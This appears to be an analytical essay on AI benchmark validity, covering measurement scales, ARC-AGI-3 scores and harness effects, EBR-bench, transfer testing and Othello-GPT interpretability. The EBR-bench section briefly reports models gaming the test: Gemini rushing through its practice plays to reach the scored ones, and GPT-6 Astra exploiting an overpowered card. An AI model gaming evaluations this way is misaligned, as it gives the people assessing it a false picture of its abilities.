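A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. One way to check is to see whether scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlate with each other, and whether they do so more strongly than either does with scores on a history quiz. A strong general factor makes the second condition hard to meet. If scores on all tests correlate strongly, a high score on a mathematics test is weak evidence of mathematical ability in particular.

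For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed how benchmark designers deal with such problems, using 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 32% compared models with people, and 16% used error margins or statistical tests when comparing results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The exact percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, and when two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

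Bean and colleagues give an example of a problem that is easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues also recommend testing side skills, such as following a strict answer format, on their own, and scoring each part of a multi-part ability separately.

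### Order, intervals and ratios

Even a test that measured exactly one ability might only rank models. A scale that only ranks, like finishing positions in a race, is called ordinal. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two temperatures are about 283 and 293, so 20°C is about 3.5% hotter. Kelvin is a ratio scale, which means "twice as hot" has a definite meaning.

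These scales differ in how far we can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, we can make any change that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only changes of the form y = mx + c, with m positive, and a ratio scale allows only y = mx, again with m positive. A claim about the thing being measured has to stay true under every change the scale allows.

As a count of right answers, a benchmark score is on a ratio scale, so a model that gets six questions right has 50% more right answers than one that gets four. But this doesn't show that it has 50% more ability. If we add ten easy questions that both models get right, the scores become 16 and 14, and the lead shrinks from 50% to 14% even though neither model has changed.

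*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) applies to AI an argument that the psychologist Joel Michell has long made about human testing. Michell argues that whether an attribute is a quantity is a hypothesis that has to be tested. We can test it for length by laying two rods end to end and seeing whether together they match a third, but we can't join two people's intelligence in this way. Michell objects that psychologists skip the test, choose statistical models that already treat ability as a quantity, and then report the results as measurements.

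Part of the hypothesis is testable. If a single amount of ability determined the results, a model that did better on one set of mathematics problems would not do worse on another, apart from luck. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026), an essay for general readers, describes two systems that seem to break this rule on FrontierMath. One solves about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, and the other solves 60% and 5%. Which is better at mathematics depends on how much the hardest problems count, so here the scores don't even rank the two systems.

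### Where the intervals come from

Lewis's main argument is that the S-shaped curve assumed by indices such as Epoch AI's, and not the data, decides how far apart the models are. We can see the effect by taking three successive models that score 50%, 88% and 98% on the same benchmark and asking whether progress slowed down:

| Assumed curve | Second advance as a share of the first | Apparent trend |
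|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 26% | Sharp slowdown |
| Normal (bell-curve) | 75% | Slowdown |
| Logistic, as in Epoch AI's index | 95% | Nearly steady |
| Lopsided S, score = exp(−exp(−x)) | 109% | Slight speed-up |

Data could in principle show which curve fits better. Chess organisations switched from a normal to a logistic curve because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmarks provide much less data. Lewis notes that when the researchers behind Epoch AI's method compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the two fitted almost equally well, with the logistic curve explaining 86.4% of the variation and the straight line 86.8%.

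Using many benchmarks helps only if their curves all have the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts that they do. Without that assumption, the method can rank the models but can't measure the distances between them.

Michell has also pointed out that, oddly, perfect questions would make the intervals disappear, because the intervals depend on models sometimes failing questions they could have answered. Suppose every question had a sharp threshold, so that all models above it succeeded and all models below it failed. One model might then pass the ten easiest questions and another the nine easiest, and the data would not show how far apart they were. Lewis's partial defence is that a success rate of 70% carries more information than a simple pass, but this works only if the inconsistency comes from the ability itself and not from faults in the test.

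Lewis also questions the apparent acceleration in 2024, which appears in both the capability index and METR's measure of task length. Both measures moved to harder tests around then, many of them suited to the new reasoning models. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the new tests also shifted the index towards what the new models were good at, steady progress would look like acceleration, and the two measures would agree because they shared the same flaw. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, since a real acceleration also fits the data, but the possibility makes the agreement between the measures weaker evidence of acceleration.

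### What survives a change of curve

The choice of curve matters less for broad conclusions, because every rising curve keeps the models in the same order. Lewis also finds that Epoch AI's index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same models. This supports using the index for rankings and long-term trends, but it also suggests that the exact distances between scores add little to the ranking. A ranking is a poor way to measure the speed of progress, because a company that released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one would climb a hundred places and end up with the same model.

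Some comparisons of distance also hold whatever curve is assumed. If one gap lies inside another, the outer gap is larger, so the distance on the index from GPT-3 to GPT-5 must be greater than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But which of two neighbouring gaps is larger can depend on the curve. Epoch AI's method originally estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 might be twice the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. The method's developers suggested that frequent releases had made the later step less noticeable, or that there was too little data on the older models. Lewis attributes the sizes of the steps to the assumed curve. If that is right, there is no fact about which step was larger, and neither the index nor people's impressions were wrong.

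"Twice" is meaningful when it refers to something we can count. We can convert chess ratings into strengths, so that doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. Lewis accepts that this is a true ratio scale for winning, but not for understanding chess. If all benchmark questions separated strong models from weak ones equally sharply, a similar method would give a true interval scale for answering those questions, but we would still be guessing if we treated it as a scale of mathematical or general ability. METR's task lengths also have real units, but Lewis points out that if they measured ability itself, the increase from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI.

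Intelligence may still turn out to be a quantity. Early thermometers filled with mercury and with alcohol disagreed about the size of a degree, and physicists settled the matter only after long work on both instruments and theory. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so for now a score supports some sentences and not others:

| Claim about models A and B | Does a score support it? |
|---|---|
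| "B solved twice as many of these problems as A" | Yes, because this is a count |
| "B is better than A at this kind of problem" | Yes, if the test is valid, the lead is larger than the margin of error and A isn't ahead on an important part |
| "B is generally more capable than A" | Yes, under the same conditions, for the range of tasks the tests cover |
| "Progress sped up in 2024" | Only if the result holds under other reasonable curves and the change of tests doesn't explain it |
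| "B is halfway to human level" | No, because equal steps in the score may not be equal steps in ability |
| "B is twice as intelligent as A" | No, because nobody has established equal units of intelligence or a zero point |

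## Testing whether a system does more with less

Researchers can start testing Krakauer and colleagues' idea that intelligence means doing "more with less" by counting the actions or practice examples a system uses while it learns something new, because such a count has a real zero and equal units, which index scores lack. The count doesn't measure an amount of intelligence, but it comes closer to their criterion than a percentage of right answers does.

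### Chollet's definition

François Chollet set out the best-known version of this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Without the weights for different tasks and skill levels, the formula is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)].

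Generalization difficulty is how much the test differs from anything the system has practised. Suppose two people reach the same standard at a card game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 1,000. The faster learner counts as more intelligent, unless that person had already spent years on a very similar game.

Chollet defined the quantities in the formula by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. No general procedure can calculate these lengths, so nobody can work out a language model's exact value. Testers can still observe some of the ingredients:

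| Quantity | Can testers observe it in a language model? |
|---|---|
| Skill | Yes, as a score on the task |
| Experience during the test | Yes, by counting examples, actions or repeated plays |
| Experience during training | Rarely, because most developers don't publish their training data |
| Relevant prior knowledge | No, but testers can choose tasks that need very little of it |
| Generalization difficulty | No, but testers can change a task by a known amount and see how much harder people find it |

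Training data is the biggest problem for these tests. Learning a new puzzle game in a few moves is less impressive if the model trained on thousands of others, and outsiders can't tell how much less.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started, builds benchmarks around this definition. ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026, consists of two-dimensional, turn-based puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win, usually over several levels. The games rely only on what ARC Prize calls core knowledge, basic ideas that almost everyone has, such as that objects exist and can be counted.

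Anyone can play 25 of the games online. ARC Prize tests commercial models mainly on a "semi-private" set, which is unpublished but passes through the developers' servers during testing. Keeping the set unpublished prevents a model from memorising the games in advance, but a developer can still train a model on similar ones.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

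The score depends on actions as well as success. ARC Prize based its formula on one from robot navigation, which in its simplest form gives a completed level

credit = baseline actions / actions taken,

up to a maximum of 1, and gives a failed level nothing. If the baseline is 40 actions, a player who takes 80 gets half the credit, and one who stumbles on the solution after 4,000 gets 1%. ARC Prize's own version also gives more weight to harder levels than to introductory ones.

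A score of 100% is therefore well above what an average person would get. People can solve all the games, but not every person solves every game, and the baseline leaves out those who gave up. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

In another respect, the baseline may be too easy to beat. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, which gave them a financial reason to finish games but not to save actions. Some of them probably pressed keys just to see what would happen. A model that uses half as many actions as the testers did may therefore still use more than half as many as people need.

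### Scores from March to December 2026

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. By December the best score was 100%. ARC Prize had begun testing models in two harnesses, so most of the later results come in pairs. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" uses features built by the model's developer to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

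| Month (2026) | System | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models | Below 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores in the last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. The harness must be the adapter, because the model's standard score is 81.2%.

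Many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that these figures come from different harnesses, and that TNW made the same mistake in its launch coverage. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%. That is still a gain of 55 points in under two months, so a better harness can't explain the whole rise.

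GPT-6 Astra also did well on the count of actions alone. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers thought that even a model that could solve the games would need much more exploration than a person. They found instead that once a leading model works out how a game operates, it usually needs about as many actions as people do. Their failed public prediction strengthens this evidence, because it makes it unlikely that they chose the measure to favor models.

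The wide gap between low and high ARC-AGI-3 scores may not reflect sudden emergence. The foundation's list, which runs to 20 November, has 19 scores. Ten are about 10% or lower, six are above 96%, and three are in between. But the list mixes the two harnesses, and the models come from many developers and differ in much more than scale. The scoring rule also gives almost no credit to a model that solves games slowly. Claiming a jump would first require rescoring the same games by levels completed, regardless of the number of actions, and using a single harness throughout.

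### Compact notes and custom tools

ARC Prize also read the notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself during play. The model invented a shorthand for each game. In one game, it used entries such as "rotate=(49,18)" to record which point on the screen operated each mechanism, then wrote multi-step plans in the same notation. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's more precise and denser with information.

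These notes are some of the best behavioural evidence that a system is doing more with less. A player who can continue from a few lines of notation has found something close to a coarse-grained representation in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. The evidence would be stronger if someone altered a line of the notes and found that the model's moves changed to match. ARC Prize doesn't report such a test, and it chose the examples because they were striking.

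The evidence was more mixed when ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. Astra built a new set of tools for every game. In a maze game with guards, for example, it wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and deal with moving patrols. This looks more like "more with more", or like Kilov's archipelago of specialised modules, although the programs may all have drawn on the same few ideas about searching and planning. Comparing the programs across games would show how much Astra reused.

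### How two settings tripled a score

OpenAI was surprised when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on a set of puzzle games. It investigated and published the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The researchers found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost its early moves too.

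OpenAI then ran the model with its reasoning retained and with "compaction", which summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its score. The comparison is still fairly convincing, because the model and the games were the same in both runs and the two settings contain no information about any game. But OpenAI published only the combined effect, so we don't know how much each setting contributed.

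GPT-6 Astra's results in the two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort, fit OpenAI's explanation:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning per move makes almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference in the standard harness, probably because a model that has lost its earlier thoughts has to work them out again. Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness preserves, but nobody seems to have checked.

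### The model or the model with its software

ARC Prize says it keeps its standard harness because a shared, minimal interface allows like-for-like comparison between companies and makes a model's weaknesses easier to see, since no clever software hides them. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. In its reply to OpenAI, reported by The Decoder, ARC Prize said that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

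Identical conditions don't always suit all models equally, though. According to The Decoder, the main disagreement is over whether ARC Prize used an older type of interface that lacked some features. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning as they go, so deleting it tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. A harness that deletes reasoning may therefore disadvantage one company's models more than another's.

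The choice of harness can change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by about 2 with the adapters. With the adapters, all four models also score so close to the maximum that the benchmark barely distinguishes them.

The adapter is the better choice for comparing models with people because it is closer to the conditions of the human testers, who remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard harness also tests whether a model can write down what it needs to know. This skill is relevant here because a model that plays on from its own short notes has to compress what it has learned. If a model scores low in the standard harness but high with the adapter, that suggests it learned the game but left too much out of its notes.

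Other harnesses add abilities that the human testers lacked. One let Astra run code and gave it search programs, while the testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. ARC Prize rightly describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

In ARC Prize's public competition, the surrounding software matters even more, because entrants have to work offline on limited hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model compressed to fit on a single graphics processor. Its agents try a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single component. We can reasonably say that this system learns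 new games efficiently, but we can't say the same of the model inside it without testing it in other harnesses.

A report should therefore attribute the result to the model together with its harness. A claim about the model alone needs results from at least two harnesses and should cover only what holds in all of them. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra is far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at learning unfamiliar games, but whether it is better than people depends on the harness.

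### Learning from one play to the next

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a system learns a small game. Jobs are longer, and people get better at them over weeks by repeating similar work. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes EBR-bench, a benchmark that comes closer to testing this kind of learning. Models play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, 10 or 30 times in a row. One play takes a person two to four hours. The models get the rulebook, a card database and a map, and are told to take notes and do as well as possible in the last fifth of the plays.

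In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started at a reasonable level, probably better than many beginners, but did not improve over 30 plays. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher. An ordinary benchmark would have recorded the higher scores as progress without showing that none of the models was learning.

Epoch AI also looked at how the models played. The main danger in the game is "fatigue", which uses up a player's cards and shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, and a player choosing at random takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 and kept making the same tactical mistakes. The models also explored very little. They could choose among 32 basic types of deck, and the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet every model used a single type in at least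 half of its practice plays.

Gemini's fatigue suddenly became very low from the 21st play to the 24th because it was ending its practice plays as fast as possible to get to the ones that counted. This drop could be mistaken for learning, so these measurements also need careful interpretation.

When Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives out of 21. This suggested they had trouble using a good strategy as well as discovering one. Epoch AI later wrote a more specific guide, which helped more, so the first guide was part of the problem.

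The expert's score of 20 out of 21 comes from one experienced player's recollections of a recent game, and the range for beginners is a guess. It is safe to say that models play worse than an expert, but there is no direct support for the claim that they learn more slowly than people, because Epoch AI had not measured how quickly people improve.

Much of the apparent conflict between EBR-bench and ARC-AGI-3 results on whether models can learn on the fly comes from the results' different dates. GPT-5.5 didn't learn in EBR-bench, and it scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra came out two months after Epoch AI's report. In October, Epoch AI announced that Astra had got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned.

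A perfect score doesn't show that Astra learned anything. Astra may have spotted the card while reading the database before its first play, in which case the result reflects skill at analysis. If it instead discovered the card's power in its fourth play and used it from then on, the result is a clear case of learning from experience. Only the scores in order of play distinguish these cases, so any report on EBR-bench should include them.

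### Choosing experiments

Testers could also measure efficiency in a setting closer to real work by giving a model several open-ended problems in AI research. The model would design experiments and draw conclusions from them, and the same coding agent would run every experiment. The testers would then compare how much computation the model's experiments used with how much human experts needed for an equal result.

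This hypothetical design would avoid much of the harness problem. Because the coding agent never changes, a model couldn't win by writing better software, and the differences would have to come from which experiments it chose and what it concluded from them. Comparing the model with the best human attempt would also be stricter than comparing it with the median one.

A good result would still be hard to interpret under Chollet's definition. A model trained on a lot of AI research might need few experiments because it already had a good idea of the answers. The experts would also have prior knowledge, and nobody can measure how much either has. The reason doesn't matter to a laboratory paying for the computation, but the more a field appears in the training data, the weaker the evidence that the model learns efficiently.

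ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite strengths. Its games require little knowledge, but they are small and predictable, and each has a definite solution. ARC Prize says that Astra's result doesn't prove the system has reached AGI, partly because of these limits. Good results on both kinds of test are more convincing than a better result on only one.

### A protocol for measuring transfer

None of these tests directly measures transfer, meaning how much a system's experience with one problem helps it with a related one. Yet transfer is central to the inverse-square example, in which a person who understands the law can adapt it to a flat world. Testers can measure it by changing one rule of a task that the system has already learned:

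1. Write a new task with rules that have never appeared in public, and set the level of success that counts as having learned it.
2. Fix the budget before starting, including the number of actions, the tokens, the tools and the harness.
3. Let the system learn the task, then change a single rule without announcing it.
4. Count the actions or examples the system needs to get back to the same level of success.
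5. Give the changed task to fresh copies of the system that never saw the original, and count what they need.
6. Do the same with people, using one group that learned the original and another that didn't.
7. Repeat all of this with several different rule changes, since a single change may happen to suit one side.

The fresh copies matter because the changed task may simply be easy. The useful quantity is the share of the effort that earlier experience saved:

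savings = 1 − (actions needed after learning the original / actions needed from scratch).

Savings of 0 mean that the original task didn't help at all. Negative savings mean that it got in the way, as it seems to have done for the expert bridge players in the studies that Kilov cites. These invented results are for a game in which blocks move one square when pushed, and then, after the rule changes, slide until they hit something:

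| | System | People |
|---|---|---|
| Actions to learn the original game | 60 | 80 |
| Actions to learn the changed game from scratch | 60 | 80 |
| Actions to learn the changed game after the original | 45 | 20 |
| Savings | 25% | 75% |

The system learns either game from scratch faster than people do, so a test like ARC-AGI-3 would put it ahead. But when the rule changes, people keep most of what they learned, while the system has to relearn most of the game. The last row is therefore more informative than the first about how a system will cope when conditions change halfway through a job.

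Testers should count a player who never recovers as having used the whole budget, and also publish the share who failed. Leaving failures out, as ARC Prize does when it takes the median of those who completed a level, would make a system that usually gets stuck look quick. Running the test again with a sentence that states the new rule, similar to Gick and Holyoak's hint, would also help separate using the rule from discovering it.

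### What a count of actions leaves out

A count of actions leaves out the thinking a model does between moves. The model can write thousands of words, or run a program that tries out every possible sequence of moves, without changing the count. ARC Prize counts only actions because it wants to know how much experience of a game a player needs. But Krakauer and colleagues also require a system to use few resources, so anyone testing their criterion has to report tokens and computation as well.

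A system can take fewer actions without thinking more. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens than the standard runs. The best adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the model's $18,817 would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts by people. The gap is much wider if the human cost is counted as energy, since ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. But the model's figure is a commercial price that also has to cover hardware and the company's other costs. A fair comparison would measure both sides in kilowatt-hours, and ARC Prize gives no measurement of the energy the model used.

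None of these figures account for training. A language model is trained on far more text before its first game than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a count of moves leaves that out. It also leaves out the years of experience and the evolved brains that people bring to the games. Chollet's formula puts both the model's training and what people bring in the denominator, but nobody can measure them. The figures therefore support only a narrow claim, that GPT-6 Astra, with its prior training and in a particular harness, needed fewer actions than a typical successful player to solve games that were probably new to it.

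## Looking for compact structure inside the model

GPT-6 Astra can solve a new game in few actions, but the number of actions would be the same whether it relied on a few general ideas or a huge number of special-purpose routines. Krakauer and colleagues argue that outward behaviour can't settle this question in a language model any more than it can in a flock of birds, so the evidence has to come from the network's activity.

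Researchers have to identify a compact variable in the model's internal activity, alter it, and show that the output changes to match. To support a claim of emergent intelligence, they also have to show that the model uses the same variable in other tasks.

### Finding the board in Othello-GPT

The best-studied example is Othello-GPT, the small network trained on lists of moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on all the moves before it.

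Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or D6. The network received each square as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, with no indication of which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction for the next move in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

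To check for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. The network was therefore not recalling whole games, although its training data could have included some of the same positions, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

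The researchers then used probes to look for the board. The activity after each of the network's eight layers consists of 512 numbers, and a probe used these to classify every square as black, white or empty. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the numbers, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
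|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random parameters | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, while probes on the untrained network were wrong 25.4% of the time. Probes can therefore recover much of the board even from a network that has learned nothing, and the result to explain is the drop from 25.4% to 1.7% after training.

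To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the 512 numbers until the probe's output showed the same board with one square changed, for example from white to black. They then let the network finish its calculation, repeating the edit in each later layer because those layers would otherwise have restored information about the original board. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

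With the edit, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 ordinary positions, compared with 2.68 without it. Errors include both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones. The researchers also tried 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have memorised answers for them. The edit reduced the average there from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

Krakauer and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that the network relies on its board representation. That seems harsh given these results, but there is some reason for caution. Making the same edit in five consecutive layers shows that the predictions can follow the representation, but it is less clear that they normally do.

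Linear probes had performed poorly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated, nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The earlier probes had been trained to predict whether it was black or white. Because the players alternate turns, black belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next, and a weighted sum can't convert ownership into colour. When linear probes were trained to predict ownership instead, they were over 99% accurate from the fourth layer onwards.

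Other networks form a similar representation. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe worked even on a one-layer version. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them recovered the board layout and learned very similar features.

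### One board and many local rules

A programmer could write the rule for legal moves in a few lines. For each empty square, the program would look in eight directions for a line of the opponent's discs ending in one of the player's own. Othello-GPT's method seems much less tidy. A 2024 analysis found a neuron that roughly follows this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is often right, but if the move trapped discs in a different direction, B4 and C4 may still belong to the other player, and other rules then have to correct the mistake.

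Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how much of the network works like this. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board with a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, and allowed at most four questions in a row. In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Some of these neurons responded when a move became legal along a particular diagonal. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

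They also disabled only the neurons linked to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares outside the centre of the board, the probability of that move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways of reaching the same answer.

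Othello-GPT computes the state of the board from the moves, then computes the legal moves from the board. The board representation is compact, since it replaces a history of up to 60 moves with the state of 64 squares. The steps before and after it look like long lists of special cases. People who disagree about whether the network has a model of the board or a collection of local rules are therefore mostly describing different parts of the calculation.

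Even this may underrate the network. An ordinary program can apply one rule to each square in turn, but a network with eight layers has to check all the squares at once, using separate neurons for each, so a single general rule would look like many local checks. Researchers could test for a general rule by removing from the training data every game in which a certain square becomes playable along a certain diagonal. The network should handle the missing case if it learned a shared rule, but not if it learned separate ones.

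### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks reuse what they have learned. They looked at behaviour because the internal workings of large models are hard to understand and may not reveal how a model will act on new data. Their method examines a model's inductive bias, which is the kind of answer it tends to give when the data allow several. They finetune a trained model on a small artificial dataset in which the answers depend only on the true state of the world, such as the positions and masses of planets. If the model has learned to represent that state, it should treat two inputs alike when they come from the same state.

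The researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine everything that happens next in such a system. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of these quantities, and finetuned a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

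They also finetuned the network to predict the strength of gravity, which according to Newton is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. They then ran software that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave the true state to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases, the software recovered Newton's law every time.

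The network predicted orbits accurately but not forces. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. A simpler reading is that its force predictions followed no law, since the software always returns a formula, even when the fit is poor.

This is only an indirect test of compactness. It shows that the network had no Newtonian variables ready to reuse, but the network could have had another kind of compact description. For example, an astronomer can predict a planet's path from the shape of its ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton, without knowing anything about forces.

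Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found signs of this in similar networks. They first identified a problem in the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as an unrelated token. The network had to learn from data which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

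They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and probed for the force and for the measurements of the ellipse. The table shows the approximate share of the variation that the best linear probes explained:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

The reason becomes clear from the equation of motion. If r₁ and r₂ are a planet's last two positions, a short time Δt apart, its next position is approximately

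r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network with only two positions has to calculate something like a, while one with a hundred can fit a curve through them and continue it. The networks with more positions also predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately, so the better score went with the less fundamental description.

Liu and colleagues didn't alter the force inside the network to see whether the orbit changed, so their evidence is weaker than the Othello evidence in that respect. It still shows that a network can fail a test for Newton's variables while using another compact set.

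Vafa and colleagues also tried their method on Othello, with mixed results. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, finetuned a network on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different orders of moves that led to the same board. Their trained transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, scored 0.70 out of a perfect 1, and an untrained copy scored 0.71. But when they finetuned both to decide which colour had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

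Training had therefore given the network something it could reuse. Random labels require the network to treat the whole board as a unit, whereas counting discs requires only rough information about each square. Networks also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves, which makes sense because the original training rewarded only predicting moves.

### An internal change behind a jump

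Krakauer and colleagues consider one study of language models a good candidate for emergence through scale. In that study, test loss fell unusually steeply as the network acquired an internal structure for syntax, which also seemed to have a simpler description than what came before.

Researchers understand the internal change in more detail in small networks that learn clock arithmetic, where numbers start again after 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. A network trained on some of the possible sums soon gets all of those right and most of the others wrong. After much more training on the same sums, its accuracy on the others rises rapidly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

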